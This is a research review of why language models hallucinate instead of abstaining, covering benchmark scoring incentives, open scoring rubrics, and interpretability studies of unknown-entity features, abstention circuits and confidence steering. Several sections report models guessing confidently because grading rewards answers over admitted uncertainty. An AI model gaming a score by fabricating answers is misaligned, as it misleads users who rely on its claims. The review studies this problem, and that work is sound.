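A review of ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025 found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. In SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems, a model gets the same score for a broken fix as for saying it can't find one. The exception was WildBench, in which other models grade responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response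 that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so guessing may still score higher than admitting uncertainty.

Humanity's Last Exam, which introduces a set of 2,500 very hard questions, also reports models' calibration, meaning how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Calibration doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated.

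In their SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, Kalai and colleagues tested each model twice, once with the question alone and once with an added line explaining that only right answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
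| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models are given only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but a penalty of just 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models are told that guessing is expected, GPT-5-mini scores higher even without a penalty.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Telling it to guess cut its abstentions by 61.7 percentage points, but its right answers rose by only 5.8 points, while its wrong answers rose by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, its guesses were right about 9% of the time, so abstaining was the better choice for any wrong-answer penalty above about 0.1.

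The proof and the survey establish an incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues add that developers in effect optimise these scores when they choose data, architectures and training methods, which is plausible but harder to measure. Their own example shows that this pressure is limited, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than the older model. Other causes are also possible, such as users preferring a confident reply.

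### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination benchmarks would help much, because lower scores on many accuracy tests would outweigh a good score on one of them. They propose instead adding the scoring rule to each question in the main tests, which they call an *open rubric*. A prompt might include the rule that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Partial credit for abstaining is equivalent. For example, "I don't know" could earn 0.75 points if the designer wants the model to abstain when it is less than 75% likely to be right.

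In ordinary tests, a model that abstains may simply have misjudged what the examiner wanted. An open rubric removes this ambiguity by stating how answers are scored. It also removes a reason for developers to reject methods that reduce hallucination. In an experiment with four frontier models, one such method, a simple consistency check, lowered accuracy on ordinary SimpleQA questions but raised the score under every stated scoring rule.

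The main weakness of open rubrics is that users rarely state a scoring rule. Someone asking for a birthday doesn't say how harmful a wrong date would be, so the model has to infer that from the request. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that grading answers as right, wrong or absent leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess October". A good score under open rubrics would therefore show that a model can adjust its guessing to stated stakes, but its behaviour when the stakes are unstated would need a separate test.

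### Questions with no good answer

One direct way to test whether a model will abstain is to ask it questions whose answers it could not know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of questions that models should often decline to answer definitively. These include questions that have unknown answers, leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective judgment or depend on outdated information. Across 20 models, larger size made little difference to abstention. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in maths and science, the subjects this training concentrates on.

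The grading argument plausibly explains this. If training rewards a model only for reaching the right final answer, and every training problem has one, the model is never rewarded for concluding that a problem can't be solved. However, the comparison doesn't rule out other causes, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Reasoning reduced hallucination overall on HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. But models that reasoned more also gave longer answers with more claims that could be wrong, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Error rates on the benchmark fell with model size, from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5.

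GPT-5-nano did far better on a test of invented bacteria. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 species names and asked 57 models how much they knew about each one. Some names were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and some were invented Latin names, such as "Solispira lumina". The rest combined a real genus or species name with an invented word, as in "Mycobacterium ferrum". The prompt told the models to respond "NA" if a name was not a real species or they had no information about it.

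Across all models, 33.6% of responses indicated some knowledge of the invented names. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a small open model. An error in this test is milder than a made-up birthday, because a response counts as wrong even if it only rates the model's knowledge as "limited" and doesn't describe the species. But the test is also very easy to pass, since the prompt includes the correct response.

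GPT-5-nano succeeded partly because it was cautious. When Münch and colleagues asked about real bacteria, it also answered "NA" about twice as often as most other models. Its results on the two benchmarks also show how poorly one test predicts another. A model that rejects nearly every fake species when "NA" is one of four options may still make things up when a user asks for a detailed explanation.

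The wording of the prompt also mattered. Llama-3-8b-instruct accepted 98% of the invented names under a short prompt. A longer prompt with the "NA" instruction, which let the model abstain, reduced this only to 97.5%. The rate fell to 74% when the prompt also defined each level of knowledge in concrete terms, such as the number of scientific articles about a species.

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

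The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

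The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A rate of 59% therefore means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly and abstained or got the answer partly right on the rest. The rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong, so a model that answered 99% of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the remaining 1% would have a rate of 100%.

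Two models from late 2025 show how much the denominator matters. The figures for Claude 4.5 Haiku come from Jackson and colleagues and those for Gemini 3 Pro from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The columns for wrong answers follow from the other two, ignoring partly right answers:

| Model | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
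|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Haiku abstained far more often when it lacked the right answer, and it gave wrong answers to fewer questions overall. But the answers it did give were more likely to be wrong, because it could answer far fewer questions correctly. The hallucination rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, so it isn't the chance that a given answer is false.

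Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page gives rates on the new version of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon also took first place in the firm's main ranking of models that month (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports the newest rates, from 17 November, as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra also had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test, so a model can have extensive knowledge and still guess often.

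The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each error loses 1 point. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Carbon's score and hallucination rate together imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on 5%. Fable was right on 68%, which implies that it was wrong on about 22%. Fable would rank first if only right answers counted, but Carbon ranks first when the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

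Companies' own hallucination figures can differ widely from independent measurements. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. Users can't tell from these figures how often the model will be wrong unless they know which questions were asked and what denominator was used.

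Recent changes within model families support the view that hallucination isn't inevitable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. Google's fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in about a year, a drop too large to attribute to the revised questions alone. Grading may have contributed, since AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the firm's main ranking, which gives developers who want to lead it a reason to reduce guessing. But GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second with a rate of 59%, so a model can still make up for the penalty elsewhere.

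## Do models represent reasons not to answer?

Training incentives help explain why a model guesses, but not what happens inside it when it does. When DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday, its activations may have contained no sign that it didn't know the date, or they may have contained one that had too little effect on the output. Developers would need to train the model to form such a sign in the first case and to strengthen the sign's effect on its answers in the second.

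### Four tests

In the earlier case, a model answers "3 July" from a web page, then reads a note that the page is about a namesake. An internal state would explicitly represent this defeater if it met four conditions. It would carry *information* about whether the page still supports the date, which a researcher could read from the activations. It would be *specific*, responding to the loss of support and not to every odd name or harmful request. It would *influence* whether the model repeats "3 July". And it would indicate the *type* of problem by differing from the state that a rebutting defeater, such as a civil register with another date, produces.

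A successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information. To test whether that information affects what the model does, researchers have to change the activations, and most do this with *directions*. At each token and layer, the activations are a list of numbers (2,304 in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B), and a direction is a list of the same length. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Researchers can compare two directions by their *cosine*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

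### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a *sparse autoencoder* to look for signs of missing knowledge. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a *feature*, which is active at a token if it appears in the sum for that token.

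"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Gemma 2 2B on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. It then searched for features that were active on the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse. One feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

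Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse to discuss a famous basketball player. In one example, steering with the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The features also affected recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them retrieve facts from the end of a name. The unknown-entity feature made these heads attend to the name less.

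These features pass the information test, and they track more than rare spelling, because the labels came from the model's own right and wrong answers. But they are less specific than a defeater for a particular answer must be, since a model can recognise Adam Kalai's name and know his papers without knowing his birthday. The model also made little use of them when assessing its own knowledge, since it tended to answer "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, even when it didn't.

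In a related model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that comes closer to representing "no grounds". It is active on sentences reporting that the cause of a fire is still under investigation or that someone's condition was not disclosed. The feature tended to be more active just before the model gave a wrong answer than just before a correct one, with an AUROC of 0.73. This is a correlation, so the feature could be a by-product of uncertainty with no effect on the answer.

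### Declining by default

A 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku traced a longer chain of features, or *circuit*. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises the study as finding that a refusal circuit is active by default and that features for known entities suppress it.

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude responds that it has no record of him. Its "can't answer" features activate for almost any user message, and nothing about Batkin's name turns them off. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known entities, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-entity features for Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

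This reverses the default acceptance described earlier, because the model starts from "can't answer" and recognising a name defeats that. The mechanism fails when recognising a name is a poor guide to knowing the answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The study found no feature representing the proper undercutter, which is that recognising Karpathy is no reason to think one can list his papers.

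Tests of whether the features influence the model's answers also gave mixed results. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the prompt about Michael Jordan did not make the model decline to answer, and interesting effects often required setting features far above their values in the original prompts.

### Steering a feature and using it

When steering changes a feature this much, its effect is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, first repeated the steering experiment with the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B. Steering raised abstentions from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then changed the feature at only the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstentions by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the value reached in the steering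 experiment, which was higher than on any normal input, raised abstentions by 12 points.

A further test swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. *Installation* copies a feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into one about a known entity, which should make the model abstain more. *Removal* does the reverse. Che and Li expressed each effect as a share of the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question. For comparison, they tested features that make a verb agree with its subject, and the average difference between a model's activations for known and unknown entities:

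| What they swapped | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average known–unknown direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Grammar features, Pythia 70M | 95% | 95% |

Gemma abstained on unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often than on known ones, but installing the unknown-entity feature moved abstention by only about 3.4 points. None of the four effects for the two published features was clearly different from zero. The high scores for grammar show that the method can detect a feature the model uses.

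In Llama, installing the direction almost reproduced the natural difference, but removing it had little effect. Redundancy could explain both results. If several parts of the network carry the same information, adding it in one place can be enough to make the model abstain, while removing it from one place leaves the other copies working. A weak removal effect is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use a signal.

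The known-entity feature did no better in a test of recall. Gemma answered questions about a video game more accurately when they used its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", rather than "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it.

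### Perfect detection that pushes the wrong way

Steering a model along a direction that detects missing knowledge can make it fabricate more. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1. The average difference between the two sets of activations also separated them perfectly. But steering with that difference made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

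They also built directions from the weights that turn activations into token scores. One contrasted cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The", and worked as a detector. Another contrasted refusals such as "cannot" with openings such as "Yes", and controlled whether the model refused. The two directions were about 83 degrees apart (cosine 0.12). Galeone and colleagues suggest that copying outweighs the warning, because at the last layer the activations for the Norlandia question pointed overwhelmingly to the token "Nor". Turning the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusing one raised refusals from 13% to 60% on subtler inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", with one new error among 55 questions about real things.

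The angle between the two directions can't be the whole explanation. They were almost as far apart in Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, yet that model refused every question about invented things. Its refusals must depend on some other connection between detection and output.

Perfect detection of invented names may also partly reflect their unusual tokens rather than a lack of knowledge. The size of the name's input vector, before any processing by the network, was enough to identify invented names with 83% accuracy. However, one attention head separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the model also represents how much information it has about them.

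Both teams studied the same Gemma model and computed an average difference between known and unknown entities, but installing Che and Li's version increased abstention, while adding Galeone and colleagues' version reduced it. Che and Li worked at the end of the name and Galeone and colleagues at the end of the prompt, and the two teams changed the activations in different ways. We therefore can't predict what an intervention will do just from knowing that it uses "the model's unfamiliarity direction".

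### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Instead of starting from a signal and testing its effect, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, started from the decision and looked for what produces it. They compared the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its response. Some tokens begin an abstention, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and they counted all others as beginning an answer. The *commit-abstain margin* is

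Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token.

Δ is the score of the best answering token minus the score of the best abstaining token. If these score 14 and 12.5, Δ is 1.5. A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and a negative Δ predicts that it will abstain. The sign of Δ matched what models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

The study covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three benchmarks. One benchmark contains questions that have no definitive answer, another pairs questions with passages that don't answer them, and the third has multi-step questions with a supporting document missing. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but it was zero or higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models' activations contained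 usable information about unanswerability in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but the models were often set to answer anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues used *causal gating* to find the components responsible. They put a gate on the output of every attention head and every MLP, the block in each layer that processes tokens separately. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued training twice, once with pressure to open all the gates and once with pressure to close them. Gates on components that don't matter to the margin follow the pressure. A component counts as commitment-promoting if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed under pressure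 to open. Together, these two kinds made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

The components that promoted answering tended to come earlier in the network. On unanswerable questions, the running total of contributions to the margin rose through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model went on to abstain. When the model did abstain, the total then dropped sharply. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to make the model abstain. The late components seem to correct the earlier push towards answering, but often not by enough. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B ended with a margin of +3.25 despite late contributions towards abstaining.

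The labels "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" can mislead, because the gates respond to the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that does nothing on answerable questions and lowers the margin by 5 on unanswerable ones would be an ideal sign of unanswerability. But closing its gate would make the two kinds of question harder to tell apart, so training would keep the gate open and the method would label the component commitment-promoting.

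This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components made models answer more, not less. Switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered switches the other way (3.4%). AUROC also fell by 0.17 on average, but by only 0.03 when the abstention-promoting components were removed. Much of the information about whether a question is answerable therefore seems to lie in the commitment-promoting components, even though their name suggests that they only push towards answering.

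Amplifying the components by a factor of up to 3 also had a rather indiscriminate effect:

| | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the components that promote abstention reduced false answers by about 10 percentage points and increased needless abstentions by about the same amount. This resembles moving a threshold more than strengthening a reason to abstain. False answers persisted at amplification factors of up to 1,000, but Che and Li's objection to oversized interventions applies here too.

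The circuit's individual contributions contain more information than the margin, which is their sum. For example, +4 and −3 give the same total as +1 and 0. A small network given the contributions as separate inputs made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the margin's sign, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. This shows that the extra detail is useful, but not that the original model uses it.

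The evidence of influence is stronger for the circuit than for the entity features, because removing the circuit's components disrupts the decision much more than removing the same number of other components. The circuit provides weaker evidence that models distinguish between types of reasons. An open question, an uninformative passage and a missing document are different reasons to abstain, but the margin reduces them all to one number. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as DeepSeek-V3's error about Kalai's birthday.

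### Do models answer or decline by default?

Two accounts of how models abstain are easier to reconcile than they seem. In the Claude study, the model declines unless it recognises something, while in the Commit-Abstain Circuit, commitment builds up first and abstention has to overturn it.

The Claude study uses "default" for features that are active on nearly every user message, while Nguyen and colleagues use it for the order in which contributions accumulate across layers. A model could have "can't answer" features that are active on every message and still build up a lead for answering before those features affect the output. Some of that lead may also come from how the margin is defined, because it compares a selected set of abstaining tokens with the entire remaining vocabulary.

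Training also affects whether a model declines to answer. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining seems to produce a tendency to complete the sentence, and later training adds a tendency to decline when the model speaks as an assistant. Some developers may have trained the second tendency more strongly than others. Llama 3.2 1B declined to answer about all of Galeone's invented entities, while Gemma 2 2B fabricated answers about roughly 70% of them.

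The questions also differ, since Michael Batkin is an unknown name, while an uninformative passage can be about a famous person. If familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, those features would be off even when a passage about a famous person doesn't support an answer, and only a later correction could stop the model from answering. If so, false answers should be more common on unanswerable questions about famous people than on matched questions about invented people. Measuring the margin and the known-entity features in the same model would test this.

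### Separate signals for separate reasons

A single general "don't answer" state would fail the specificity test, however well it controlled the output. Itai and colleagues compared three reasons to abstain in Qwen3 4B, using pairs of questions that differ only in the relevant words. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear. Other pairs swapped a real novel for an invented one, or a harmless request for a harmful one. For each reason, the researchers took the average difference in activations between paired questions as a direction.

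At the layers where steering worked best, the cosines between the directions were 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. The cosine between two random directions in a space of this size would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, so the three directions are mostly distinct but overlap slightly. This overlap can affect the model's answers. When asked who played "Susie Trenton", a character who doesn't exist, the model expressed uncertainty. After the researchers subtracted the direction for *harm*, it named an actress, "Emily Lacey", who also appears to be invented.

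In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found a shared direction for refusing, using 213 sets of four contrasting prompts. Signals specific to missing knowledge or to safety emerged mainly in the upper layers. They describe this as the model committing to refuse and then specifying the grounds. If that order is right, the reason a model gives may come from later processing than the decision to refuse, so "I don't have that information" would be weak evidence that missing knowledge caused the refusal.

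*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) has the closest result on the difference between "false" and "no grounds". It trained probes to sort statements as true, false or neither in 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The probes found a signal for these statements that differed from the signals for both true and false. Ordinary probes, trained only on true and false statements, often classified the "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence.

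This separates a lack of information from evidence of falsehood, which is part of the type test. However, every "neither" statement contained invented names, so unfamiliarity alone could produce the signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested influence only for the directions that mark truth. Steering along the truth direction from their own method changed the probability the models gave to correct answers. Whether the "neither" signal affects anything is unknown.

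### Missing grounds and defeated grounds

Signals for "unfamiliar" and "unanswerable" resemble undercutting defeaters because they count against giving an answer without implying that any particular answer is false. But a defeater removes support that an output already had, and a model that has never encountered Staakess had no support for placing it in Marbate. No model in these experiments is given grounds for an answer and then learns that those grounds are bad, so the experiments can't show whether models represent this loss of support.

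An experiment could create such cases with invented people, so that memory can't supply the answer. A prompt might include page A, which gives Mara Ellwood's birthday as 3 July, and page B, which says that she is an architect. The researchers ask for her birthday and vary one addition to the prompt:

| Addition | Sensible answer | Undercutting signal for page A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 July | Off |
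| Page A is about a namesake | I don't know | On |
| Page B is about a namesake | 3 July | Off |
| A civil register gives 9 October | 9 October | Off |
| Page A is about a namesake, but a civil register also gives 3 July | 3 July | On |
| Page A is about a namesake, but a later note retracts this | 3 July | Off |

The additions about pages A and B use nearly the same words, including "namesake", so a probe that separates them must pick up which page the birthday depends on. The case where the register gives 9 October separates an undercutter from a rebutter. When the register gives 3 July, as page A does, the model should still answer even though page A no longer supports the date. This case separates an undercutting signal from a general tendency to abstain. The retraction tests whether the signal disappears when the evidence for it is withdrawn, as reinstatement requires.

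After training a probe on such prompts, the researchers should test it on other undercutters, such as a corrupt scan or a red light in a factory. They could then apply Che and Li's swaps, copying the signal from the prompt that discredits page A into the one that discredits page B. This should turn "3 July" into "I don't know", and the reverse swap should bring the date back. Neither swap should make the model favour 9 October or stop it from naming the capital of France. If the probe worked on new undercutters but the swaps had no effect, they would have to repeat the swaps across several layers and tokens, because redundant copies of the signal could hide an effect at any one of them.

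## Do models act on their own confidence?

A model can have a usable internal signal that it doesn't know something and still answer, as Gemma 2 2B did when its unknown-entity feature had almost no effect at natural strength. Two experiments from 2026 directly tested whether models' confidence controls when they abstain, and the results seem to conflict. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that confidence predicted abstention in four large models far better than anything else they measured. Moon found that 12 versions of small open models hardly changed their behavior when the confidence required of them rose from 50% to 90%.

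### Confidence measured before abstention is possible

Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers are absurd, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about who won an engineering award. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results describe models that already abstain fairly often.

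In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling, which gave a confidence score that the option to abstain could not have influenced. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to decline to answer, and told the models it was "better to be safe than sorry".

GPT-4o then declined 56.6% of the questions. The researchers compared its first-phase confidence with three rival explanations: the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and its wording and topic. Confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any rival. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. But confidence alone improved the prediction of abstention only modestly (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means no improvement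 over predicting the average rate).

Acting on confidence also did not make GPT-4o good at choosing which questions to decline. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. If its answers were the same in both phases, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

### Steering Gemma towards and away from answering

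The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in the best answer. They took 25 questions where this margin was large and 25 where it was small, all of which the model had answered correctly, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector. On 500 other questions, adding the vector to the activations lowered the abstention rate from about 28% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. The added vector was at most 6% of the size of the activations, so Che and Li's objection to oversized interventions applies less here.

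A mediation analysis then attributed about 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the answers, and about 26% to a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

The 67% is less informative than it looks. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than each of the four answers. The measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of "5", so it comes close to restating the decision it is meant to explain. That probability was also used to build the steering vector. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a direction in Gemma's activations controls the choice between answering and abstaining, but weaker evidence that this direction represents confidence in the answer itself. Steering also had little effect on accuracy. As the share of questions answered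 rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, much as it would after moving the threshold on a score that predicts correctness rather poorly.

### Stated confidence has its own effect

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its first-phase answer and asked it to rate its confidence using one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These labels were little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence based on token probabilities. Yet they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token-based confidence. In Gemma, the labels predicted abstention better than token-based confidence did.

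Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models evaluate their answers separately from generating them. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that a model tends to be cautious about certain subjects, so it chooses low confidence labels and abstains on the same questions without evaluating any particular answer. The researchers controlled for wording and topic, but their measures captured only 23% of the variation in a standard numerical representation of the questions.

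Gemma's activations just before the answer contained more information about abstention than the two confidence measures combined. A probe on these activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after controlling for both measures. It is still unknown what the extra information is.

### Telling a model where to stop

In the fourth phase the prompt set a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. It told the model to rate its confidence privately, answer if this was above the threshold, and otherwise output "5" to consult an all-knowing model. For GPT-4o the threshold and the model's own confidence had about equal effects. Its fitted rule, in percentages, was that it abstained half the time when

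stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of 46%, although a model following the instruction would keep answering until the threshold reached 80%. Even at 100% confidence the formula gives only 82%. GPT-4o took both numbers into account but was much more cautious than the instruction required. The models differed widely:

| Model | Abstention rate with no stated threshold | Stated threshold at which 80% confidence led to abstention half the time |
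|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 76% |

Whether Gemma responds to a threshold depends on the wording of the prompt. Under the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and based Gemma's figure on the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

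### Scoring rules in frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tried their open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the full SimpleQA test in its ordinary free-text form. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each of them scored below 0, which is what a model would get by abstaining every time. Moon quotes the scores, in points per question:

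| Model | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at the lower threshold, or fewer than 90% at the higher one. At the higher threshold each error loses 9 points, so a model that answers 60% of the questions and gets 73% of those right scores 0.6 × (0.73 − 0.27 × 9) = −1.02. The score alone doesn't show why the model lost points. A model that follows the rule perfectly but overestimates its chances of being right will lose points, and so will one with good estimates that answers even when they fall below the threshold.

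According to Moon's summary of RiskEval, a 2026 study by Jiawei Wang and others, the models abstained at nearly the same rate when the stated penalty for errors changed, and they would have scored higher if a program had applied the abstention threshold to their stated confidence afterwards.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got better abstention from a prompt with three parts. It asked for a confidence score, announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. Under these payoffs a model should answer when it is more than 70% sure. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it guess, so they could see what it had withheld. Their main measure, *J*, is the share of would-be errors withheld plus the share of would-be right answers given, minus 1. Abstaining at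 random gives 0 on average and perfect selection gives 1. The results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, show what each part contributed:

| Prompt | Questions answered | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 0.44 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 0.38 |
| Without the payoffs | 76% | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence score | 25% | 0.30 |

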